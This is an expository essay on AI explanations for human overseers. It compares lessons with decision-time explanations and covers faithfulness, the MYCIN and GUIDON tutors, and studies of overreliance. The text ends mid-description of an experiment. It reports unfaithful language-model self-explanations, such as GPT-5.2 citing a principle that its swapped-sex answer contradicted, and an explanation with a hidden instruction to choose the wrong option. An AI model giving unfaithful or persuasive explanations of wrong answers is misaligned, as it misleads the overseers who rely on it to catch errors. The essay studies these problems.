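# AI explanations that teach human overseers compared with explanations of single decisions

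## Two uses of an AI explanation and how each is tested

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation can be a few highlighted words, a heat map over an image, a worked solution, or a paragraph in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. One of the main hopes for explanations is that they will help overseers, the people responsible for judging an AI system's outputs and catching its errors, decide which outputs to accept and which to reject. In experiments, explanations have helped only some of the time. This seems to be partly because people use them in two different ways.

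Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or as fakes written by people who never stayed at the hotel. One review praises "Chicago" for a wonderful stay but names no particular place in the city. The model classifies it as fake, and the explanation highlights words that the model associates with fakes, including "Chicago". The researchers explain that this association arises because people who imagine a stay tend to mention the city, whereas a real guest would mention specific places.

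A person can study this explanation and a few others like it before starting work, then judge new reviews without the model. An explanation that people study before or apart from the decisions it should improve is an *instructional explanation*. A person can also see the explanation during the work, beside the model's verdict on one review. An explanation that appears beside a single AI output while a person decides whether to accept that output is a *decision-time explanation*.

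An explanation can be worded identically for both uses, but its purpose differs. An instructional explanation succeeds if the person judges later cases better, including cases that come with no explanation. A decision-time explanation succeeds if the person accepts the output being explained when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, even if they remember nothing of the explanation afterwards. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes of explanations, including justifying individual decisions and long-term learning about the world or the model. Most explanations are imperfect in some way, so it matters which of the two uses still works with an imperfect explanation.

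### Why an overseer might need either

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide that work into monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. They say monitoring depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. A decision-time explanation adds a cue. For example, a diagnostic tool might highlight a suspect region in a brain scan. If the region shows no bleeding, whether the radiologist recognizes this depends on what they already know, which instruction can add to.

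Overseers often have to judge outputs that they could not have produced themselves. This can be possible because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a maze. Deciding whether any path leads from entrance to exit may take an exhaustive search, but if the AI draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to the computational problems called NP-complete, whose solutions are hard to find (as far as anyone knows) but quick to verify.

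They argue that most tasks in the research literature offer no such shortcut. Nobody can confirm that a review is fake by looking at the highlighted words. The overseer also needs some knowledge of fake reviews or of the model, and a lesson is one way to acquire it. Lessons are more pressing because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, routine reliance on AI gives people less practice and so may erode the expertise they need to oversee it.

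### True of the task, faithful to the model

An explanation can be wrong about the task or about the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides notation that helps to separate the two. For a case X, f(X) is the correct answer, g(X) is the model's answer, and z(X) is the model's error, which equals 1 when f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 when they agree. An explanation is *true of the task* when its claims about the subject matter, f, are correct, and *faithful to the model* when it describes what produced g(X).

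The "Chicago" example contains both kinds of claim. The simpler of the models that Lai and colleagues used adds up a weight for each word, and "Chicago" pushes the total towards "fake". An explanation that says this is faithful. The claim that people who imagine a stay name the city rather than a particular place is about fake reviews. It could be true, but presenting it as the model's own reason would be unfaithful, because nothing in a list of word weights represents an imagined stay. A faithful explanation can also teach people something unhelpful. Chen and colleagues point out that the word may be important partly because crowd workers wrote the dataset's fake reviews about Chicago hotels. To that extent, the model's real reason would be of little use to someone judging reviews of Boston hotels.

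Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what faithful explanations can do at the moment of decision. If a person already sees the model's answer to a case, an explanation derived from g alone cannot improve their grasp of f or z for that case unless they bring some knowledge of the task. They give the example of an alien sorting texts by topic. The alien can learn from the highlighted word "basketball" that the model ties this string of letters to sports, but cannot tell whether the model is right to do so.

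How an explanation affects people depends on what they already believe. When a model labels a review fake and highlights the word "Chicago", one reader, who is checking the verdict, thinks that a city's name can have no bearing on honesty and suspects a model error. Another, who is learning the task, takes the highlight as information about how fake reviews are written. If the review really is fake, only the second reader ends up nearer the truth.

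Faithfulness sounds hard to test, since nobody can simply read off what produced a language model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a workable criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They score it as

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

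If an observer predicts 70% of the model's answers without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.30. Other language models acted as the observers in tests of 18 models, most of them from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generation or smaller open ones. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations contained information about the models. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

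The two uses make different demands on these properties. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and give the example of an explanation that cites employment stability when the model never used it. A trainee loan officer who learns from it that unstable employment raises the risk of default may have learned something correct and useful. The rejected applicant, who wanted to know why the system refused, gets a false answer. A justification whose only purpose is to reveal the model's reasoning has no value if it is unfaithful.

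Not every decision-time explanation has that purpose. The path through the maze is equally good evidence whether the program found it by search or by luck. Fok and Weld therefore call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation improves a decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, partly agree. They want people to treat a language model's account of itself as an argument to evaluate, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the reader can check the argument independently. Readers who can check it don't need to know where it came from, but faithfulness matters a great deal to those who have to trust the model's account of itself.

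Lessons can also be about the model, and these do need to be faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. A heat map marked the stretch of each chart that the AI supposedly used, and the researchers set its overlap with the stretch actually used at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted 20 more with the heat map still visible and the AI's answer hidden. They predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the experiment does not establish whether small departures from faithfulness are harmless. Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

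### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong explanations

An AI's answer can be right when its explanation is wrong, and vice versa. The table shows the four combinations, with constructed examples from the hotel task. A "right explanation" here is one that is true of the task. Concrete details, such as a description of the bathroom, are more typical of genuine reviews, and the false reason in the right-hand column reverses this pattern.

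| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model flags a fake because it names the city and no particular place. | The model flags a fake because it describes the bathroom. |
| **Wrong answer** | The model flags a real guest's vague review because it names the city and no particular place. | The model flags a real guest's review because it describes the bathroom. |

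The vague but genuine review shows that an explanation can be useful for teaching but misleading about a single decision. Its explanation relies on a pattern that holds for most fakes, so it would work well in a tutorial. Shown beside the verdict on this review, it gives the overseer a plausible reason to make a mistake.

The fake that the model flags for describing the bathroom is the opposite case, because accepting the verdict leads to the correct decision even though the explanation teaches a false rule. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a 2023 manifesto on open problems in the field, raises the possibility that a poor explanation could also lead people to reject correct advice. That may not be the usual response. Earlier research summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that most people who see a correct answer with a flawed explanation try to reconcile the two before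 they doubt the answer. Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common in at least some systems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports them for 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small, older language models, though the rate may differ for larger ones.

When an AI's answer and explanation are both wrong, the explanation can still persuade the person making the decision to accept the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found language models' explanations convincing even though the answers were incorrect.

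### Three measures

Researchers test these uses with three measures that are easy to confuse. *Assisted accuracy* is how often people are right while they can see the AI's help. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI output, usually measured as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. An *unassisted post-test* measures the same skill after the experimenters remove the AI's help.

Assisted accuracy depends on how good the AI is. In a yes-or-no task, let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right, a the rate at which people accept its right answers, and r the rate at which they override its wrong ones. Then

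assisted accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r,

and overreliance is 1 − r. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised a from 69.9% to 74.6%, while r stood at 40.0% without them and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Assisted accuracy therefore rose from about 62% to about 65%, and people caught no more of the AI's errors than before. If the AI had been wrong on three cases in four, the same rates would have produced 47.5% without explanations and 46.9% with them.

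A participant who accepted all of the AI's answers would have scored 75%, better than either group, with overreliance of 100%, while one who rejected them all would have scored 25% with no overreliance. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) wrote in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* that they knew of no experiment in which explanations had significantly raised accuracy in a way that greater trust in a better-than-human model could not account for. For this reason, many researchers look for *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The car-price participants did not reach it, since the AI alone would have scored about ten points higher.

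Neither measure shows what people have learned. Among people who had studied a tutorial in the hotel-review experiments, those working unassisted were right about 60% of the time, and those shown highlights were right more than 70% of the time. A researcher who tested only with highlights would therefore have overestimated how much people had learned. Even someone who does well on a post-test because they have become better at spotting fakes alone may still defer to a confident AI verdict. The most informative test of a lesson for overseers is probably to show them new AI outputs without explanations and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

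### Designing explanations for learners, and the case for distrust

In their position paper *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) propose that designers of AI explanations draw on what psychologists and educators know about learning. They would set learning objectives first and judge an explanation by whether people meet them. Earlier research suggests that people can learn more by producing explanations than by receiving them, and that they prefer simple explanations that demand little effort. This preference may be why people often learn little from explanations they find satisfying. The paper recommends explanations that provoke further thought, but only where the benefit justifies the effort.

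Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty also suggest that explaining the algorithm may be unnecessary. It could be enough to tell people about a model's limitations or let them probe it with their own inputs. These approaches require less faithfulness to the algorithm, but what people learn from them must still be true. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty recognise that a model may have picked up a spurious correlation, and that people who study a misleading regularity can learn less than they would have without it. The paper reports no experiment, so its argument relies on research about human explanations.

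Martens and colleagues argue for caution about AI explanations in general, and trace bad ones to seven causes: an explanation may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable from one run to the next, incoherent, unnecessary, cherry-picked, or may expose private or proprietary information. The harms they describe include wrong decisions, unfair treatment, manipulation and the rejection of good advice, and they conclude that a poor explanation could do more damage than a prediction with no explanation. Their examples are mostly constructed, and most concern explanations of single decisions. In one example that involves learning, fraudsters study a card company's explanations of why it flagged certain payments so that they can avoid detection.

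They observe that people who receive explanations must currently assess the quality themselves, and they favour placing more of that burden on developers. One way to do this is *vetting*, which means checking an explanation against known answers or expert judgment before people rely on it. Vetting suits a lesson better than a justification. A teacher can test the rule about "Chicago" on reviews already known to be real or fake, and drop it if it fails. A justification comes with a new verdict, before anyone involved knows the right answer.

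## MYCIN and GUIDON, where decision traces were reused for teaching

Researchers at Stanford University built the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It asked a doctor about a patient, worked out which organisms were probably responsible, and recommended drugs. Experts on infectious disease had supplied its rules, and it could display those rules to explain what it was doing, so it looked like a good source of lessons for medical students. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975 and wrote his doctoral thesis on it, tried to use the program to teach them.

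### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules, with numbers for the strength of the evidence. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show several of them at work. In paraphrase, Rule 037 reads:

> If the organism is Gram-negative (one of the two groups a standard stain divides bacteria into), is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

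The rule also gives weak evidence (0.1) for a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it started from what it needed to find out and worked backwards through its rules. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about identity. One of these, Rule 003, requires the organism's category, so finding the category became the goal and led to Rule 037. MYCIN had already established that the organism was a Gram-negative rod that could grow with or without oxygen. It had no rule to determine whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, so it asked the doctor.

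Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, listed the conditions it had already established, and showed the rest of Rule 037. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down the chain. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When the doctor asked how it had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

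MYCIN could explain its decisions because it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. The programmers had built the rules from about 60 basic functions and written an English template for each function, so the program could translate any rule into text. The doctor therefore read a translation of the rule MYCIN was using, which almost guaranteed that the explanation was faithful to the model.

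### A tutor built on the rules

Clancey's tutor, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes how it taught from MYCIN's rules, which by then numbered about 450. GUIDON presented a sick patient, and a student playing the consultant asked for more facts and proposed organisms that might be causing the illness. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's for the same case. About 200 further rules governed the teaching, such as when to quiz the student and which medical rule to mention next.

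Clancey already thought that typing WHY and HOW was an inefficient way to learn. A student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover all of MYCIN's reasoning, so GUIDON took more initiative. But he still expected MYCIN's rules and explanations to provide most of what GUIDON taught.

Some of the teaching worked well. In one sample session, a student proposed three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*, for a patient with serious burns. In MYCIN's reasoning, three facts pointed to *Pseudomonas*: the burns, a low white blood cell count, and a hospital-acquired infection. The last two also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned. GUIDON inferred that the student had probably considered only the burns, and asked which facts suggested the two missing organisms.

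*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) calls another session, which went badly, a pivotal example. A student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. Yet one of MYCIN's own rules links *Neisseria* with patients aged 15 to 55. MYCIN had not yet applied that rule because some of its other conditions were still unknown, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that mattered medically. Its reply accurately reflected what MYCIN had concluded so far but was medically false.

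### What the rules left out

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reports that it was surprising "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". Clancey concluded that the rules left out three kinds of knowledge: strategy (the plan for what to consider next), structure (how the concepts in the rules relate to one another) and support (why a rule is correct).

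The rule about alcoholism shows how MYCIN's rules left strategy unstated. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The order makes MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis before it considers what kind, and that the meningitis is bacterial before it considers which bacterium. The age condition is there only to stop MYCIN asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The people who wrote the rule understood this, but MYCIN stored the conditions as a plain list. A student who typed WHY would see the list without learning that alcoholism was the actual evidence and that the other conditions controlled when to consider it.

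Sometimes there was no strategy to explain. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, then asked three questions relevant to another organism, and then asked whether the patient had lost their spleen, which bears on the same bacterium as alcoholism. It asked about alcoholism first because that rule had a lower number. This explanation is completely faithful, but it doesn't help someone learning to diagnose patients.

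Clancey illustrated structure with a rule about white blood cells. If the count is below 2.5 (thousand), the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas* (0.5) and *Klebsiella* (0.5). A doctor can reason that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which makes a patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live harmlessly in the body, including these three. MYCIN's rules left out these intermediate steps and did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Another rule names the same three organisms for meningitis patients taking steroids, which also weaken the immune system. A student who memorised both rules would learn them as unrelated facts and miss the pattern a doctor would see.

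The clearest example of missing support is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, for example if the infection might kill the child and no other drug is available. Wallis and Shortliffe point to a similar gap in a rule that combines the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule omits the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

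This kind of knowledge matters most in unusual cases, which are also when an overseer is most needed. Clancey recalls an outbreak of a rare fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, where the fungus lives. Freak winds had carried the fungus to them. The outbreak didn't fit the usual rules about who was at risk, but someone who understood how the disease spreads could still make sense of it.

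MYCIN could solve ordinary cases despite these omissions. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) reports that it had shown a high level of expertise in formal evaluations. The program could do without the reasons behind its rules because those reasons rarely change from one patient to the next. Experts often do without them too, and many physicians could not justify rules they followed when Clancey's group asked them to. So a trace can be completely faithful to the program and consist of medically sound rules, yet still teach poorly.

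Clancey thought that a false explanation could be useful. Medical students had long learned to picture bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis rather than viral or fungal meningitis. Biologists later discredited this account of why glucose falls, but the mnemonic still works because the link between low glucose and bacterial meningitis is real, and doctors have evidence for it that does not depend on the story. It does not follow that faithfulness gets in the way of teaching, or that any plausible story will do. A student who used the story to work out something new, such as which other infections lower glucose, could easily go wrong.

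### NEOMYCIN and the missing trial

Clancey and Reed Letsinger responded by rebuilding the program as NEOMYCIN, which separated the strategy for diagnosis from the facts about diseases. Much of the strategy came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. The researchers taped him teaching and noticed that his advice often contained no medical terms. He told one student, for example, to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in".

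They wrote this kind of advice into meta-rules, which are rules about how to use the medical rules. One meta-rule applies when two candidate diseases differ in some feature, such as location or duration, and makes the program ask a question that separates them. In a sample case, a four-year-old boy had double vision, and the candidates were a brain abscess and chronic meningitis. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place. NEOMYCIN therefore asked whether the boy had neurological signs that pointed to one part of the brain.

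MYCIN also had meta-rules, but they mixed strategy with medical detail. In one, a pelvic abscess was a reason to try rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about Gram-positive rods. A student could apply the underlying principle, to consider common causes first, to any disease, but it appeared nowhere in the rule. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 meta-rules, grouped into 29 tasks such as testing a hypothesis, and Clancey and his colleagues had rewritten the WHY and HOW explanations to use them.

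In NEOMYCIN, the researchers changed how the program reasoned, which made its explanations both faithful and worth teaching. The strategy in an explanation was the one that had selected the question. Students might have learned from a commentary on good diagnostic strategy added to MYCIN, but it would have been unfaithful, because MYCIN did not choose its questions that way. The researchers made less progress on support. Clancey preferred to avoid what he called the "bottomless pit of support explanations", since each medical reason raises a question about the chemistry or biology beneath it.

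Clancey set a sensible standard in 1979 that after using GUIDON, a student facing new and difficult cases should ask for the relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions. This is close to an unassisted post-test, but none of his papers on GUIDON and NEOMYCIN from 1979 to 1986 reports such a test. The 1979 paper mentions only "early experience", which suggested that sessions became tedious unless the tutor chose its topics carefully. Preliminary runs of NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, but these measured the program's diagnoses, not what students learned. Another program, designed to infer a student's reasoning from the questions they asked, was tested only on "synthetic" students, which were altered versions of NEOMYCIN.

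The nearest thing to evidence about learning comes from Beckett's own teaching. The researchers analysed how his best student reasoned and found that the student followed the procedure Beckett taught in class. This evidence is limited to one student, chosen for being good, and a human teacher. The *Neisseria* session is direct evidence that MYCIN's rules could mislead a learner. NEOMYCIN's designers reasonably believed it would teach better, but this remained untested.

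### Clancey's second thoughts

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) changed his mind about support, the reasons attached to a rule. He had originally thought of these reasons as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but do not prove it correct. People can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He thought a rationale should instead record what had gone wrong when the previous version was used. Anyone vetting a rule should therefore give more weight to its record on known cases than to an expert's convincing reason for it.

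Clancey also came to reject the idea that teaching meant transferring knowledge from experts to a program and then to students. He wanted students to learn where a program's categories came from, what experts disagreed about, and when the categories were misleading. He wrote that if he had held this view in 1975, he would have begun by giving medical students MYCIN itself, along with cases that showed what it could do. He would then have challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it failed on, and to explain why. GUIDON offered little practice of this kind. It drew its cases from a library that physicians had approved, and it treated MYCIN's conclusions as the standard for correcting the student.

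## Explanations shown beside single answers in human-AI teams

GUIDON turned MYCIN's explanations into lessons, but most later research on AI explanations has placed them beside a single answer that a person must accept or reject. By 2020, many experiments had found that people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation made better decisions than people working alone, which seemed to show that this approach works. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people, so people could have improved just by trusting it more. In one experiment on fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

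### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly, and people in pilot tests had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%.

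About 100 people took part in each version of each task. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and an argument of one or two sentences prepared by the researchers for the LSAT questions. Some groups saw support only for the recommended answer, while others also saw support for the AI's second choice. In an "adaptive" version, support for the second choice appeared only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants found out after each item whether they were right, but they took no later test without the AI, so the experiments did not measure what they learned.

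On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time. This is complementary performance, because it is also higher than the AI's own 84%. Those who also saw highlights supporting the recommended answer reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the other two tasks, people and the AI together also did better than either alone, and no form of explanation improved significantly on the confidence score. Highlights picked by a researcher did no better than those picked by the software, although more people called them useful.

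These averages combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in that task were on reviews that people found easy, and participants may have learned from these obvious errors to trust it less.

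Explanations may have made wrong answers more acceptable for several reasons. The software highlighted the words that best supported the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many negative reviews contain some praise, so if the software highlighted a positive sentence at the start, a reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending. Participants also saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, and first impressions tend to last. Finally, in 409 accounts of how participants had used the AI, only 17 people mentioned using an explanation to check its reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

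The adaptive explanations made people agree less often with low-confidence recommendations, but accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer must then find the right one.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people often accept wrong answers because checking them is too much work. In their account, a person chooses between accepting the AI's answer, doing the task alone, and using the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking becomes attractive when it is much easier than doing the task alone, or when a correct answer is worth more. By this reasoning, the LSAT explanations were unlikely to reduce overreliance, because reading and assessing one takes about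 as much effort as answering the question.

The experiments tested the account on mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and for some participants it also drew a path there. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so the mistake was visible on the screen. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Of the 340 people in the first experiment, half worked through 30 easy and medium mazes, and the AI was wrong on six. The other half worked through only 15 mazes, all hard, because each took longer.

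Without a drawn path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard mazes it reduced overreliance, and people also chose the right exit more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit on medium mazes too, so their account seems to predict the direction of the effect better than how hard a task must be before the effect appears.

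In further experiments, the researchers changed one factor at a time, such as the effort needed to check an explanation or the payment for a correct answer. Written directions ("left, up, right...") describe the same route as a drawn path, but the reader has to match each word to a step in the maze. People given written directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people given drawn paths, and about as many as people given no explanation. Raising the payment for each correct hard maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

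In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This suggests people will reject an answer if they can see it is wrong. But few real systems could offer such a signal, since a program that can detect its own illegal moves could usually avoid making them.

### Paths that people can follow and words that they cannot check

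Fok and Weld, who also worked on the review and LSAT experiments, argue more generally that an explanation shown during a decision can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They add that the explanation need not allow complete verification if it makes verification easy enough. To support this, they classified 29 results from earlier studies. In 24, the explanation did not allow verification. People and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two in 21 of these, and in the other three they may have done so without help from the explanations. In the remaining five, which include the mazes, the explanation allowed verification and the team did better than either partner.

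The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were working from results that had already been published. At least one of the five successes is also debatable, because it comes from a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues had listed among the studies without complementary performance.

The mazes fit the argument well when the AI is right, because a path that crosses no wall shows that the answer is correct. But if the path crosses a wall, the person learns only that the AI has no good reason for its answer, and must still find the way out. The path would be much less useful if the AI had to name the nearest of three exits, because a single path shows that one exit is reachable but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit in that case only if they could see the shortest path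 to each exit.

Highlighted words rarely give a reader anything comparable to follow. Fok and Weld describe an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects. That praise is a sensible reason to call a review positive, but the writer goes on to criticise the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. A reader can quickly confirm that the highlighted words are there, but to judge whether the review is positive they have to read the rest, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

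Highlighting can help people check an AI's answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in an encyclopaedia they trust, they have their answer. Highlights can also expose a mistake, for example if a program diagnoses lung cancer and marks a spot outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often has a credible reason for a bad decision. No explanation could settle some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can know.

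They also object to overreliance as a measure. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but it counts as overreliance whenever the answer is wrong. This objection is fair for someone who only wants the best decision on average. It is weaker for an overseer, whose job includes finding the rare errors, because someone who always defers will find none.

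### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

Even when people can check an answer, they may not do so. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to eight reading-comprehension questions. The source text, about 150 words long, stayed on the screen. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Depending on the group, they saw highlights chosen by software or by other people, written explanations from ChatGPT or from people, sentences taken from the text, or no explanation.

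One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the text, his son extended the title Khagan to him. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and its highlights included the words "posthumously declared". Those words appear in the text beside the wrong answer, so the highlight makes the mistake look well supported.

Overall, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. People who found the explanations more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.26), and so did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). On one set of questions, the group shown highlights chosen by software was the most accurate, at 81%, but gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness. The group shown highlights chosen by people found them much more helpful but scored 72%. A group with no highlights scored 79%. Pafla and colleagues describe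 this as a dilemma, because a good explanation of a wrong answer can lead people to accept the mistake.

Their evidence is only suggestive. Half the AI's answers were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to distrust it, and the differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant. Some groups had only 15 people, too few to detect a small effect, and the effect of explanations seems to be small. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Pafla and colleagues cite, found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to an AI's advice.

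The experiment also complicates the argument about verification. People who were shown sentences from the text as a guide to where to look did no better than people who saw no explanation. The text may have been so short that the evidence was already easy to find, as it was in the easy mazes.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The models in those experiments are several generations old, but newer experiments, many with explanations written by language models, have mostly confirmed that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that such explanations raised people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve average accuracy.

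People may not read an explanation if they already agree with the answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict which university students would drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then decided. They spent about half as long on the suggestion when it matched their first choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the people tested missed it. All of them had already agreed with the AI about that student. An explanation is therefore unlikely to correct a mistake that the person and the AI share.

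When the AI disagreed with them and gave a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These are descriptive comparisons of small groups, but they suggest that the novices could barely tell good advice from bad.

Links to sources had a different effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no questions and a fictional AI assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. They chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants accepted so many wrong answers even without an explanation.

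| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links without an explanation led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. Checking the links probably doesn't account for all of the benefit, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some participants also said that an answer without links made them suspicious.

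### How rough an explanation can be

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Thirty percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article. Another had three paragraphs that a search program had picked because their wording resembled the answer's. A third had a language model's fluent explanation of the answer, which usually defended it.

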